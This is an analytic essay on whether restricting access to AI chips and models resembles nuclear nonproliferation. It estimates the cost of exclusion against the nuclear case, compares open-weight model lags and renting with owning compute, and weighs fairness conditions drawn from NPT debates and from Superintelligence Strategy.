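One reason for a country to own chips and download a model is that its interests may diverge from a foreign supplier's. The country can then keep its hospitals' software running through a diplomatic quarrel, keep confidential records at home, adapt the model to languages that foreign companies neglect and negotiate better prices for foreign services. *The Open-Weight Paradox* adds a security argument. If suppliers restrict access without offering an acceptable alternative, users turn to smuggled chips, unofficial tools and providers beyond Western oversight, so regulators may see less than before.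 This is plausible, and chip smuggling into China supports it, but the argument is strongest against outright denial, because a reliable and affordable service would give most users little reason to go elsewhere.

A country could use foreign services for work that benefits from the best available model and keep a reserve of open weights on domestic or regional chips for work that must not stop. Downloaded weights do not run out or expire, so a country can stockpile them, which it cannot do with API access. The reserve could be fairly small, since 758 H100s could handle everyday questions for about 23 million people.

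Suppliers could make such a mixture more attractive by contracting to give notice before a withdrawal, or by promising that customers could keep using an older model while officials investigated a new one. Either promise would have made the June interruption less disruptive if it had bound the US government as well as the company. Dennis and colleagues recommend that any commitment to share benefits come with credible assurances. So far, the United States has offered no country a general guarantee of this kind.

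The country's army could also use a domestic reserve. This is a small drawback for a supplier mainly concerned about frontier training, because a few hundred chips are far too few to train a leading model in a reasonable time. A supplier that wants to keep AI out of a rival's armed forces would have to oppose even the reserve, which would leave its customers with no protection if the service stopped.

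## What exclusion costs a country in nuclear power and in AI

A country that rents foreign AI services, or runs downloaded models on a few hundred chips, still has AI, though it may be somewhat worse or less secure than what the country would have with unrestricted access to the best chips. The size of this shortfall matters for step 4 of the argument against nuclear-style restrictions, which is the claim that a country loses far more by being excluded from AI than from nuclear technology.

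To calculate exclusion cost, let B be a year's benefit with access, S the same year's benefit from the best substitute, and T the number of years that exclusion lasts. Then:

Exclusion cost = (B₁ − S₁) + (B₂ − S₂) + … + (B_T − S_T)

A country denied compute loses little if substitutes give it nearly the same benefit. People who call compute indispensable are usually thinking of its total benefit rather than how much it adds over the substitutes. The losses can continue after a ban ends if the country never makes up the growth it missed.

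### Reactors and fuel plants

Nuclear reactors generated a record 2,702 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Global highlights for 2025* (2026). That was 9% of the world's electricity, down from about 17% in the mid-1990s because other sources grew faster. Substitutes are plentiful. Coal and renewables each supplied 34% and gas 21%, according to International Energy Agency figures reported in GreenTech Lead's *Renewables and Nuclear Hit 43% of Global Power Mix in 2025*.

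Some governments with full access to nuclear power have given it up. Germany has closed all its reactors, and four of the seven reactors that shut down worldwide in 2025 closed because of political decisions. Germany's example shows that a large industrial economy can manage without reactors, though it does not prove that closing them was cheap.

A country with a $1 trillion economy would lose $2 billion a year, or 0.2% of output, if exclusion denied it 100 TWh of nuclear power a year and replacing that power cost $20 more per megawatt-hour (100 million megawatt-hours × $20). The 100 TWh is a generous estimate of what nuclear power would supply, since it would take twelve or thirteen large reactors. The $20 is only illustrative, because the true difference depends on local fuel prices and could be negative.

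Pollution may matter more than the electricity bill. The World Nuclear Association estimates that nuclear power avoids about 1.25 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, compared with gas. That is 0.46 tonnes per megawatt-hour, so the country in the example would emit another 46 million tonnes a year if it burned gas instead. At an assumed $100 of damage per tonne, those emissions would add $4.6 billion of damage a year. But most of the damage would fall on other countries, and using wind or solar power instead of gas would avoid most of it.

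Few non-nuclear-weapon states have suffered this loss, because the peaceful-use bargain let them have reactors. Suppliers withheld mainly the means of making fuel, which countries can import instead. A large reactor needs about 140,000 SWU of enrichment a year. At an assumed price of $200 per SWU, that costs $28 million, or $3.50 per megawatt-hour of electricity. If dependence on foreign suppliers raised the enrichment price by a fifth, the country with 100 TWh would pay an extra $70 million a year, but it would save the cost of building an enrichment plant. Most countries have therefore lost almost nothing economically by not having a fuel plant.

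Countries without a fuel plant gave up security of supply, but only a few, such as Iran and India, have suffered from that, during serious disputes with their suppliers. They also lack a quick route to a bomb, which some governments would count as a loss, but suppliers withheld the technology precisely to deny them that route.

### Where the compute is

AI compute is far more concentrated than electricity generation. *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that 72% of the compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. The United States has about 30 times as much per person as China.

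The American lead is growing. The United States took 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news service report based on the same Epoch data. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but they are slower on average. Epoch estimates that five companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

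American allies have little of the world's compute. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, puts the European Union's share at less than 5% and reports no publicly known large cluster operating in Australia, Italy or South Korea. Companies in these countries could buy chips freely, so export controls are not the main reason. Permits and grid connections slow new data centres: a large one takes about 42 months from approval to operation in Germany and 40 in South Korea, compared with 24 in the United States. A small share of the world's compute is therefore weak evidence that anyone has excluded a country.

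A lack of domestic AI chips is weak evidence that a country lacks access to AI, because a data centre in Texas can serve customers anywhere with a good internet connection. People in nearly 150 countries use AI, according to GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* (2026), although the United States and China control most of the infrastructure. The distribution of chips is a good guide to who could train a frontier model or cut off a customer, but it doesn't reliably show who benefits from AI.

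### What AI might add to growth

Economists disagree widely about the size of B. Daron Acemoglu of MIT gives the most cautious well-known estimate in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2025). He multiplied the share of work that AI would profitably take over within ten years, about 4.6%, by the average saving on that work, about 14%. This gives a productivity rise of 0.66% over the decade, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, also started from the share of jobs exposed to AI but allowed for wider adoption. In September 2025 it projected that generative AI would raise American output by 1.5% by 2035.

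The OECD study *Macroeconomic Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 Economies* (Filippucci et al., 2025) estimates that AI would add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in the countries best placed to use it, such as the United States and Britain. The gains would be up to 50% smaller in some others. These estimates combine experiments on individual workers with projected adoption and a model of how industries buy from one another.

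Anthropic had its own model estimate the time saved in 100,000 conversations with users. In November 2025, it extrapolated from those estimates that AI could add 1.8 percentage points to annual labor productivity growth in the United States. In January 2026, it lowered the figure to between 1.0 and 1.2 after allowing for tasks that the model failed. Even the lower figure may be too high, because Anthropic sells the model and its customers probably use it for the tasks where it helps most.

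At the high end of growth estimates, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu examined in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023) whether AI that could replace most human labour would speed up growth about tenfold, to roughly 30% a year. They argued that AI workers, unlike people, could be produced with the proceeds of growth, so the workforce could grow as fast as capital. They found such growth plausible but cautioned against high confidence, because regulation and physical bottlenecks might prevent it.

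The cautious estimates look dated in one respect, because AI models have since become more capable. Acemoglu based his estimate of savings on experiments in which early chatbots helped people write or answer customers. By September 2026, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) was citing a model, Claude Opus 4.6, that could complete about half of software tasks that take a person 12 hours. Better models do not automatically raise output, but they increase the share of work that AI could take over, and Acemoglu's result depends mostly on that share.

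### A $1 trillion economy with and without AI

Suppose that the same $1 trillion economy would grow by 3% a year with full access to AI and by 2.5% with none. Both rates are assumptions, and the half-point between them is near the bottom of the OECD range. After ten years:

- With AI: $1 trillion × 1.03¹⁰ = $1.344 trillion
- Without AI: $1 trillion × 1.025¹⁰ = $1.280 trillion

Output is about $64 billion a year lower without AI, 32 times the $2 billion loss from replacing nuclear power.

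If exclusion only delays the gains, the country grows at 2.5% for eight months, while it waits for AI as good as what everyone else has, and at 3% from then on. Its output after ten years is $1 trillion × 1.025^(2/3) × 1.03^(28/3), or $1.3396 trillion. The loss is about $4.4 billion a year, which is roughly the lag in years times AI's yearly contribution to growth times output.

In an intermediate case, the country permanently gets only four-fifths of AI's effect on growth, perhaps because it never has enough chips. It then grows at 2.9% and is $13 billion a year poorer by the end.

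| Denied technology | Assumed substitute | Loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel plant | Imported fuel, with enrichment a fifth dearer | $0.07 billion |
| Nuclear power | Other electricity at $20 more per megawatt-hour | $2 billion |
| Newest AI | The same gains eight months late | $4.4 billion in year ten |
| Part of the AI capacity | Four-fifths of AI's effect on growth | $13 billion in year ten |
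| All AI | None | $64 billion in year ten |

If exclusion from AI means a delay, it costs about twice as much as exclusion from nuclear power. Adding the $4.6 billion of carbon damage to the nuclear figure makes exclusion from nuclear power the more expensive of the two. Both differences are well within the uncertainty of the assumptions, so the example doesn't support the words "far more" in step 4. If exclusion means a lasting loss of even a fifth of the gains from AI, step 4 is probably right. What nuclear suppliers actually withheld was fuel plants, and even a short delay in AI costs many times more than having to import fuel.

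The half-point assumption matters too. The next table keeps growth without AI at 2.5% and changes AI's contribution.

| AI's contribution to yearly growth | Loss in year ten with no AI | Loss in year ten with an eight-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | $13 billion | $0.8 billion |
| 0.5 points | $64 billion | $4.4 billion |
| 1.5 points | $200 billion | $14 billion |
| 10 points | $1,970 billion | $195 billion |

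On the most cautious estimates, a lag in AI costs a country less than exclusion does in the nuclear example. But if AI added ten percentage points to annual growth, well below what Erdil and Besiroglu considered, an eight-month lag would cost about 6% of output, much more than in the nuclear example. For each estimate in the first three rows, a total and lasting loss of AI costs about fifteen times as much as the lag. Whether exclusion causes loss or delay therefore matters about as much as how useful AI turns out to be.

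### How far behind the substitutes are

The best evidence for delay is the progress of open-weight models. For each major open-weight release, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days since a closed model first publicly reached the same score on an index of general ability. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was at a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights, and it grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears.

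Using its own index, Epoch AI finds a slightly longer gap, averaging four months since January 2026. The gap also varies by task, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports six to seven months for cybersecurity. Developers can train their models towards published tests, so some models' scores may overstate their ability. Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached these levels earlier with models they kept private. A country also needs time to install a new model and adapt it. So although the eight months in the worked example is longer than the measured gap in general ability, it is not absurdly long.

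The leading open-weight model comes from China, the main target of the American controls, which suggests that exclusion from chips does not mean exclusion from AI. However, China's exclusion has been far from complete. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's compute, with a plausible range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad, which US rules still generally permitted as of April 2026, according to Epoch AI. The gap of three or four months is therefore the result of partial exclusion, and a fully enforced ban that also covered rentals would presumably have produced a longer one.

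Tighter controls on China could also worsen the open-weight models available to other countries. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier on 3 December by Raschka's measure. If Chinese developers fell back or stopped publishing their weights, the lag for a third country that relied on downloads would almost double, from three months to six, even if its own access to chips did not change.

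The business cost of a lag can't be determined from test scores alone. Mozilla found that the best open-weight model trailed the closed leader by three points on one index at 60% of the price, and for many jobs a slightly older, cheaper model is the better purchase. In August 2026 SemiAnalysis judged that leading open models could do many of the coding and agent tasks that closed developers earn their money from. The newsletter Interconnects agrees that costs fall sharply once an open model can do a task, but argues that the best closed models "keep unlocking even more valuable tasks". If so, the latest few months of progress are worth more than the average few months, and the simple lag calculation is too low. The effect would be greatest where companies compete for the same customers. A software company with a slightly worse tool may lose a contract, and it won't regain that contract by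 getting the better tool eight months later.

### Owning chips or using AI

In their influential paper *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the benefits of AI arrive slowly. They distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products from it, and spreading those products through an economy. The last step is the slow one, because people and organisations have to change how they work. Their main historical example is electricity. Factory owners who only replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains came decades later, after owners had redesigned their factories around many small motors and retrained their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays for AI, particularly in medicine and other fields where mistakes are dangerous.

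If they are right, a model that is four months old is hardly a handicap. A bank that will need five years to reorganise its work can start with an open-weight model and replace it several times in that time. The OECD estimates fit this view, because they differ between countries according to the mix of industries and how widely firms adopt AI, and the study does not include chip ownership as a factor.

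*The Compute Hierarchy* (Ereli, 2026) cites United Nations figures that about 5% of the population uses AI in many low-income countries, compared with two-thirds or more in rich countries. The same models can be downloaded in both. Ereli lists the barriers in the poorest countries as unreliable electricity, poor internet connections, and shortages of skilled staff and capital. Permission to import the fastest chips would remove none of these. Some useful AI also needs no data centre. Mozilla describes East African farmers who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model on the phone, without a signal.

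Ereli himself, however, thinks the inequality that matters is in who can produce AI, since a country that only uses it has no say in how others build it or whether they withdraw it. His argument is more about power than income, but producers also earn profits that users do not. Epoch estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined. An excluded country may therefore get most of the benefit of using AI and still miss out on the industry. But very few countries would have had a frontier AI company even with unlimited access to chips, so most have little to lose in this respect.

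The slow-diffusion argument was made in April 2025 about AI as a tool that human organisations adopt. It is weaker if AI takes over much of the work of improving AI, because developers can then use each new model immediately, without waiting for hospitals and banks to reorganise. Phillips-Robins and colleagues describe a milder version, in which companies that get chips sooner build better models, which bring in customers and revenue and help to produce the next generation. In that case an early lead could keep growing, and an initial delay of months would become a lasting loss for anyone trying to compete at the frontier. Users of AI elsewhere would not necessarily lose out, provided that the leaders kept selling to them.

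### Whether renting is good enough

Renting chips works well technically, even at the frontier. Epoch AI notes that most frontier developers do not own the chips they use to train and run their models. A company with a dependable contract loses little by renting.

Rented compute does not fully replace owned chips for a country under restrictions, because the country cannot depend on the rental contract. A country on good terms with Washington runs only a modest risk of interruptions like the one in June 2026, at least in its ordinary commercial work. The risk is serious for China, because the American rule of November 2026 lets the US government withhold large rentals as well as chips.

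The amount of compute is a bigger problem than its quality. Running a large workforce of AI agents takes many chips, even if the model is free to download. According to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, world capacity doubles about every seven months. At that rate, a country that kept pace with an eight-month delay would always have a little less than half the compute it would have had on time, and one that grew more slowly would fall further behind every year.

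China may be in the latter position. Epoch estimates that Huawei, China's main producer of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. Chinese models have so far stayed a few months behind the leading ones, while the gap in computing capacity has widened. Exclusion only delays a country's gains if growth depends mainly on having a good enough model, but if growth comes to depend on how many agents the country can run, the result is a lasting partial loss, as in the worked example, or something worse. Smaller countries have an easier task, provided someone will sell them the chips. Ereli thinks they can afford clusters for running models.

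### Whether faster progress makes delay more expensive

The same lag means a larger gap in ability when models improve faster. Mozilla measures ability by the length of the tasks a model completes half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. If that length doubles every D months, the leading models can handle tasks 2^(L/D) times as long as the models of a country L months behind. Mozilla estimates a lag of 4.4 months and a doubling time of 5.5 months for closed models, so the best closed models can handle tasks 2^0.8, or 1.74, times as long as models with that lag. If the doubling time fell to 3.6 months, the same lag would mean tasks 2.3 times as long.

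Economic losses need not rise in the same proportion. Mozilla notes that either kind of model can do tasks shorter than eight hours, so a country whose work consists mostly of such tasks loses little as frontier models become able to do longer ones. Each month of delay costs more when AI contributes more to growth. In the worked example, one month's delay costs about $0.5 billion a year if AI adds half a percentage point to growth, and about $1.8 billion a year if it adds one and a half points. Faster progress probably raises that contribution eventually, though slow adoption would weaken this effect.

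As of late 2026, the evidence suggests that exclusion would only delay most countries' access to AI, which makes step 4 much weaker for them than it sounds. They can download models a few months old and rent better ones, and their own slow adoption usually limits them more than access does. Step 4 is more plausible for China, which is large enough to need enormous amounts of compute and is the country most likely to lose the option of renting it. It would become plausible for many more countries if AI began to add several points a year to growth, or if developers stopped publishing competitive open-weight models.

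### What restrictions cost suppliers and allies

The supplier's most obvious cost is lost sales, but this is small while chips are scarce. If every chip that Nvidia can make has a buyer, a chip refused to a Chinese customer goes to someone else, perhaps at a slightly lower price. US officials must refuse exports that would leave fewer chips for American customers, so IFP, a Washington think tank, has studied when sales to China would do that. When a sale is likely to have that effect, refusing it costs the United States little and benefits its own AI companies. If supply caught up with demand, each refusal would lose the supplier a sale, and the money would more often go to a rival manufacturer. For now, Huawei's small output limits how many of those sales it could take.

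Allies can bear costs even when restrictions are not aimed at them. Companies in the five countries that now need licences for all advanced chips may have to wait while American officials review their orders. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled the value of a 100-megawatt AI data centre over its life and found that delay was the most expensive of the problems they considered. For a site in the United States worth about $10 billion, opening three months late costs about $178 million and opening a year late about $550 million. Most of this is delayed or lost revenue from chips that lose value as they age. The model makes many assumptions, and the figures would differ for a site in Malaysia or Brazil, but a slow review could plausibly cost the site's owner hundreds of millions of dollars.

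Some of the harm from exclusion falls on the United States. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that no democracy can build the world's AI infrastructure alone, and that the United States needs its partners' land, electricity and capital. They also calculate that an American site would be better off paying twice as much for electricity than opening a year late. The speed of the review may therefore matter more than the formal limits to countries that expect to get their licences eventually.

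## Whether unequal access can be justified

A delay of a few months is a modest loss for most countries, but another government would be imposing it on them. Step 5 of the argument against nuclear-style restrictions is that exclusion from AI is harder to justify than exclusion from nuclear technology. Other things being equal, a larger loss makes exclusion harder to justify. The justification also depends on what the excluded country was promised, whether it agreed to be excluded, and whether it is safer as a result.

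Diplomats and scholars have argued since the 1960s about whether unequal access can be justified, because the NPT explicitly lets five of its members keep nuclear weapons and bars the rest from having them. Christopher Ford noted in a Hudson Institute essay that people often debate nuclear weapons in moral terms, which is unusual for a technology that only some countries have.

### The argument over nuclear inequality

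Joseph Nye, a Harvard political scientist and former US assistant secretary of defence, published *NPT: The Logic of Inequality* in 1985. In a 2005 column in the Taipei Times, he asked whether it was hypocritical for some states to have nuclear weapons and deny them to others. He thought that an impartial person who cared about consequences could accept unequal possession if the nuclear states kept their weapons only for self-defence, took special steps to make their use less likely, helped to preserve the independence of all states, and reduced their arsenals as political conditions allowed. He judged that the NPT came close to reflecting these conditions.

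Nye argued that a state's own wishes could be overridden because other people share the risk. If a bomb endangered only its owner's population, the choice might be theirs alone. But new arsenals create risks of accident and theft, and they prompt neighbours to arm, as happened with China, India and Pakistan. People elsewhere may therefore refuse a risk they did not choose. In *Will we see more nuclear proliferation?* (The Jordan Times, 2025), he added that most states accept some inequality because "anarchic equality" would be more dangerous.

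Jaswant Singh, an adviser to the Indian prime minister, argued against unequal access in *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (Singh 1998), a few months after India's nuclear tests of May 1998. India had called for an end to testing in 1954, and Singh still preferred universal disarmament, but failing that he wanted "equal and legitimate security for all". He observed that nuclear-armed states protected almost everyone from Vancouver to Vladivostok, as well as Japan, South Korea and Australasia, but not Africa or southern Asia. India had fought a war with China in 1962, watched China test a bomb in 1964, and sought guarantees from other powers without success. Singh thought that the indefinite extension of the NPT in 1995 had made this unequal protection permanent and left India no choice.

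Singh made two different arguments. One was about consistency: if deterrence works for Western countries, why should it not work for India? The political theorist Gary Bass (2020), in *Just and Unjust Proliferation*, gives five replies to arguments of this kind:

- One state's wrongdoing does not entitle others to copy it.
- Decent societies often restrict dangerous items, from flamethrowers to morphine.
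- Breaking a norm does not abolish it.
- A country may be worse off with a nuclear arsenal.
- The right remedy for an unjust world order is fairer policy, which more bombs do not provide.

Bass adds that a strict demand for consistency would put no limit on the spread of nuclear weapons. Soon after getting its own bomb, Mao Zedong's China offered to help Indonesia get one.

These replies are strong against the argument from consistency but do not address Singh's other argument, that India faced nuclear-armed neighbours without protection. Bass himself counts self-defence among the more convincing reasons for acquiring the bomb, though he thinks most governments that invoke it do not stay within its strict limits. He holds the established nuclear powers to the same standard and concludes that they have a duty to work towards disarmament.

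In *Justice and Fairness in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2013), Nina Tannenwald argues that fairness also affects how well the NPT works. She accepts that international rules can impose unequal burdens if the inequality has a principled basis. For the NPT, that basis is a bargain in which most states renounce the bomb and the five recognised nuclear-weapon states work towards giving it up, so the inequality has to be temporary. Non-nuclear-weapon states increasingly believe that the five intend it to last. Tannenwald notes that states with no weapons programme make this complaint too, which counts against the claim by some American conservatives that it is cover for such programmes. She argues that resentment makes non-nuclear-weapon states reluctant to accept further obligations, such as stronger inspections. The effect of resentment is hard to prove because diplomats have reason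 to present self-interest as principle, and she grants that security and economic interests also play a part.

### Six conditions, and how far the NPT meets them

None of these writers offers a complete test, but together their arguments suggest six conditions for justifying unequal access:

1. The restriction is necessary and proportionate. No milder measure would work about as well, and the harm averted is greater than the loss caused.
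2. The excluded countries become safer too.
3. They receive something for what they give up.
4. They consented.
5. The privileged countries accept restraints of their own.
6. The exclusion can end.

The ban on new nuclear arsenals is the restriction that best meets the tests of necessity and proportionality. Some theorists think that more nuclear-armed states would mean fewer wars, because nobody would dare to attack them. Nye called this the "porcupine theory" and replied that it assumes perfect rationality, stable command of the weapons and an absence of serious civil wars. A country loses no electricity or medicine by not having a bomb, and most countries lose very little even by going without a fuel plant.

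The security gains are real but uneven. Most members are safer because their neighbours have also renounced the bomb and accepted inspection. But Tannenwald notes that some states have their own nuclear deterrent and others have an ally's, while the rest must rely on law and morality. India would have been in this last group, so Singh's complaint is strongest on this point. In The Jordan Times, Nye warned that even protected states were reconsidering their position as the United States weakened its alliances. They had also seen Russia invade Ukraine after guaranteeing its territory in return for Ukraine giving up the Soviet weapons stationed there.

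*The NPT Review Process and Strengthening the Treaty* (Franceschini, 2012) describes two inequalities under the treaty. Five states have a monopoly on permitted weapons, and about three dozen have most of the civilian technology. The treaty promises disarmament in Article VI to address the first inequality and cooperation in Article IV to address the second. Suppliers have partly kept the promise of cooperation, but when they press countries to give up enrichment, those countries see a second sacrifice that many richer states have not made. Franceschini adds that many non-aligned countries care less about the technology than about having their rights recognized and being treated with respect, which suppliers cannot provide by selling cheap fuel.

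Consent is one of the treaty's strengths. Almost every state has joined, and it does not bind India, Israel or Pakistan, which never joined. But some members agreed to its permanent extension in exchange for promises that others did not keep. In 1995 Arab states let the extension pass without a vote only because the conference also called on every state in the Middle East, including Israel, to join the treaty. A conference on ridding the region of nuclear weapons, planned for 2012, did not take place that year. Egypt's ambassador said that his region had been "tricked into giving concessions for promises that never materialized".

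The NPT falls furthest short on restraint by the five countries it recognises as nuclear-weapon states. Egeland (2021), in *The Ideology of Nuclear Order*, recalls the traditional view that the five held their weapons as a "temporary trust". The number of warheads has fallen substantially since 1986. But when he wrote, all nine nuclear-armed states were modernising their arsenals, and governments had completed none of the main steps towards disarmament, such as bringing a full test ban into force or ending the production of fissile material for weapons. The five also accept inspections only voluntarily, and no agency monitors disarmament the way the IAEA monitors peaceful use.

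India is the one country whose exclusion has ended, and the way it ended set a poor example. Its agreement with the United States gave it nearly all the benefits of NPT membership without requiring it to join the treaty or give up any weapons. Ghoshroy, who had advised opponents of the deal, argues in *Taking stock* (2016) that its main purposes were to open the Indian market and gain a partner against China. The results fit this account, though trade might have grown anyway. American trade in goods with India roughly doubled between 2006 and 2014, while India's nuclear capacity rose only from 3.3 to 4.8 gigawatts in ten years. The end of the embargo also let India import advanced components that its space programme and electronics industry had lacked.

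India escaped exclusion from civilian nuclear trade by building a bomb and becoming strategically useful, while states that had kept their promise not to build one were still waiting for the five recognized nuclear-weapon states to disarm. Pakistan asked for the same exception, did not get it, and blocked talks on a treaty to ban the production of fissile material for weapons. This makes the NPT easier to defend as a ban on new arsenals than as permanent permission for those five states to keep theirs.

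### Chips and models under the same conditions

Nye's argument about risk applies directly to a bomb, which endangers outsiders and has no civilian use, but less directly to an AI chip, since a hospital that uses one to analyse scans endangers nobody. If a supplier refuses the hospital's order because another buyer might misuse the chip, it withholds a benefit as a precaution. The closest nuclear parallel is suppliers' refusal to sell enrichment plants, when they offered fuel instead. The case for restricting chips therefore depends more on compensation, restraint and a way out of the restriction than the case for banning bombs does.

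Governments agreed to the NPT, but the United States imposed its chip rules on the excluded countries, which did not negotiate them and cannot withdraw from them. A supplier is normally free to refuse a sale, as nuclear suppliers insisted when they negotiated Article IV. The American rule on remote access goes further by limiting how much computing a data centre in a third country, such as Malaysia, can rent to Chinese companies without a licence. A government needs a stronger reason to restrict trade between two other countries than to withhold its own goods.

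The excluded countries have also received little in return. The United States withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have given larger chip allowances to governments that accepted American security terms. It has not guaranteed foreign customers continued access to AI services, and has not agreed to limit its own largest training runs in exchange for other countries' restraint. Article VI of the NPT at least obliges the nuclear-weapon states to negotiate on disarmament.

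A Chinese company has no clear way to end its exclusion, because the American rules depend heavily on where it is headquartered, whatever its conduct. Washington relaxed the rules in January 2026 after months of lobbying by Nvidia. As with India, commercial interests helped to end an exclusion that good behaviour had not ended. AI offers a way out that nuclear technology lacks, because developers of open-weight models soon release models that match recently exclusive abilities. Exclusion from any given level of ability may therefore be short, even if exclusion from the frontier continues.

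An international agreement could supply the missing consent. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, conclude that nonproliferation combined with norms of use is the only multilateral approach to powerful military technologies that has a strong historical precedent. They think it may be a necessary foundation for governing AI but could work less well than it has for nuclear weapons. They find no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. This suggests that mutual restraint would be the hardest part of an AI agreement to negotiate, even though it would do the most to make the agreement fair.

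Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest reconsidering an international monopoly, which many scholars and policymakers favoured in the early nuclear era. It would require less invasive monitoring but might erode national sovereignty. A monopoly would also treat states more equally, since none would own the most dangerous systems, but it would give great power to whoever ran the shared institution.

### The case for restriction and the case against it

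Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang make a strong case for restriction in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They aim it at "rogue actors", by which they mean terrorist groups and small pariah states. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000, even though its members had limited expertise. Hendrycks and his co-authors fear that AI could guide a similar group through making a far deadlier pathogen. They propose three layers of protection:

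- Chips: officials would license sales, inspect data centres and use location features in the chips to detect smuggling.
- Weights: companies would guard their most capable models against theft, and governments would agree to forbid the release of models with the skills of an expert virologist.
- Safeguards: developers would filter dangerous requests and check the identity of researchers who need fuller access.

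They want technologies that favour defenders to spread widely, and would restrict those that favour catastrophic attacks. A pathogen, for example, can reproduce faster than scientists can develop a cure. An attacker needs to find only one software flaw in a power grid or water system, and the owners may leave known flaws unrepaired for years because they cannot easily shut the systems down.

Restrictions aimed at terrorists meet the most important conditions for justifying unequal access. They make people in every country safer, including countries with no AI industry, and legitimate researchers can still get access. Terrorists are not owed compensation for losing the means to attack others.

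*Superintelligence Strategy* gives less support to a technological embargo on China. Hendrycks and his co-authors consider it implausible to protect model weights from a rival superpower's best spies, and warn that trying would drive away many of the Chinese researchers on whom American companies depend. They hope that China will secure its own chips against terrorists out of self-interest, and note that the United States helped Russia secure its nuclear material after the Soviet collapse. They rely mainly on deterrence to deal with rival states, and expect each superpower to sabotage any AI project that seems likely to give another lasting dominance.

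Critics of restriction worry about concentrated power. If only a few companies or governments can train and run the leading models, everyone else depends on their prices, rules and goodwill. Hendrycks and his co-authors partly support this worry. They expect AI chips to become a basis of national power and think that a state with sole control of superintelligence might reshape world affairs on its own terms. Chip controls that preserve one country's lead could bring that outcome closer. Sabotage might stop a superpower from gaining a monopoly, but smaller countries would have to hope another superpower carried it out on their behalf.

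Hendrycks and his co-authors attribute the objection about concentrated power to people who oppose all restrictions, including controls on chip sales to adversaries, and reject that position as neither credible nor coherent. Their reply does not answer a more moderate critic, who might support strict protection for dangerous model weights but object to limits on how many chips Poland or India can buy.

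Resilience is an alternative that does not deny anyone access. It means making a society harder to harm, for example by repairing software, improving vaccine production and stockpiling protective equipment. Narayanan and Kapoor favour it over nonproliferation. It also helps against attackers whom chip controls cannot stop, such as those who have already downloaded an open-weight model or who use no AI. If resilience would avert as much harm at a similar cost, the restriction is unnecessary and fails the first condition.

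Hendrycks and his co-authors also want more resilience, and describe nonproliferation as a way to gain time for it. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether the defences can be ready soon enough. A filter on a public model can work immediately, whereas replacing the software in a country's water systems may take many years. But a government can justify a restriction as a way to gain time only if it uses that time to build defences. If it restricts access to chips for a decade without replacing the water systems' software, the excluded countries will have gone without chips for little benefit.

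### How much risk a restriction must remove

Suppose that a restriction costs C dollars a year and that the catastrophe it is meant to prevent would do H dollars of harm. If the restriction lowers the yearly probability of that catastrophe by Δp, it averts an expected Δp × H dollars of harm a year. It breaks even when:

Δp = C / H

Let H be $10 trillion, a little under a tenth of the world's yearly output. The following table applies the formula to the losses already estimated for a $1 trillion economy. The last column shows when the excluded country would break even on the restriction, assuming it would suffer 1% of the harm.

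| Effect of exclusion | Cost per year | Cut in yearly probability needed, counting everyone | Cut needed, counting only the excluded country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other electricity replaces nuclear power | $2 billion | 0.02 percentage points | 2 percentage points |
| The gains from AI arrive eight months late | $4.4 billion | 0.044 percentage points | 4.4 percentage points |
| No AI at all | $64 billion | 0.64 percentage points | 64 percentage points |

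A delay in AI could be worth imposing if it reduced the chance of catastrophe from 0.1% a year to 0.056%. Total exclusion could be worth imposing only if the chance started at 0.64% a year or higher, and at 0.64% it would have to eliminate the danger completely. The required reduction grows with the number of countries restricted. If their economies totaled $30 trillion, a delay would have to cut the yearly chance by 1.32 percentage points, and total exclusion would have to cut it by 19.2.

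The last two columns differ because the country that pays receives only a small part of the protection. Suppose that delaying one country's AI cuts the yearly probability by 0.1 percentage points. The world avoids $10 billion of expected harm a year at a cost of $4.4 billion, but the excluded country avoids only $0.1 billion of harm and is $4.3 billion worse off. Other countries could compensate it in full and still be $5.6 billion ahead. If they don't, the restriction still passes a test of total benefit, but one country pays the full cost of protection that mostly benefits others.

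The probabilities are disputed, and there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate them. An official who believes that the delay cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points will see $10 billion of benefit for $4.4 billion of cost, while one who believes it cuts the risk by 0.01 points will see only $1 billion of benefit. The calculation cannot show which estimate is right. The size of the harm is also uncertain. If it were $1,000 trillion, every required cut in risk would be a hundred times smaller, and a government could defend almost any restriction by assuming a large enough harm.

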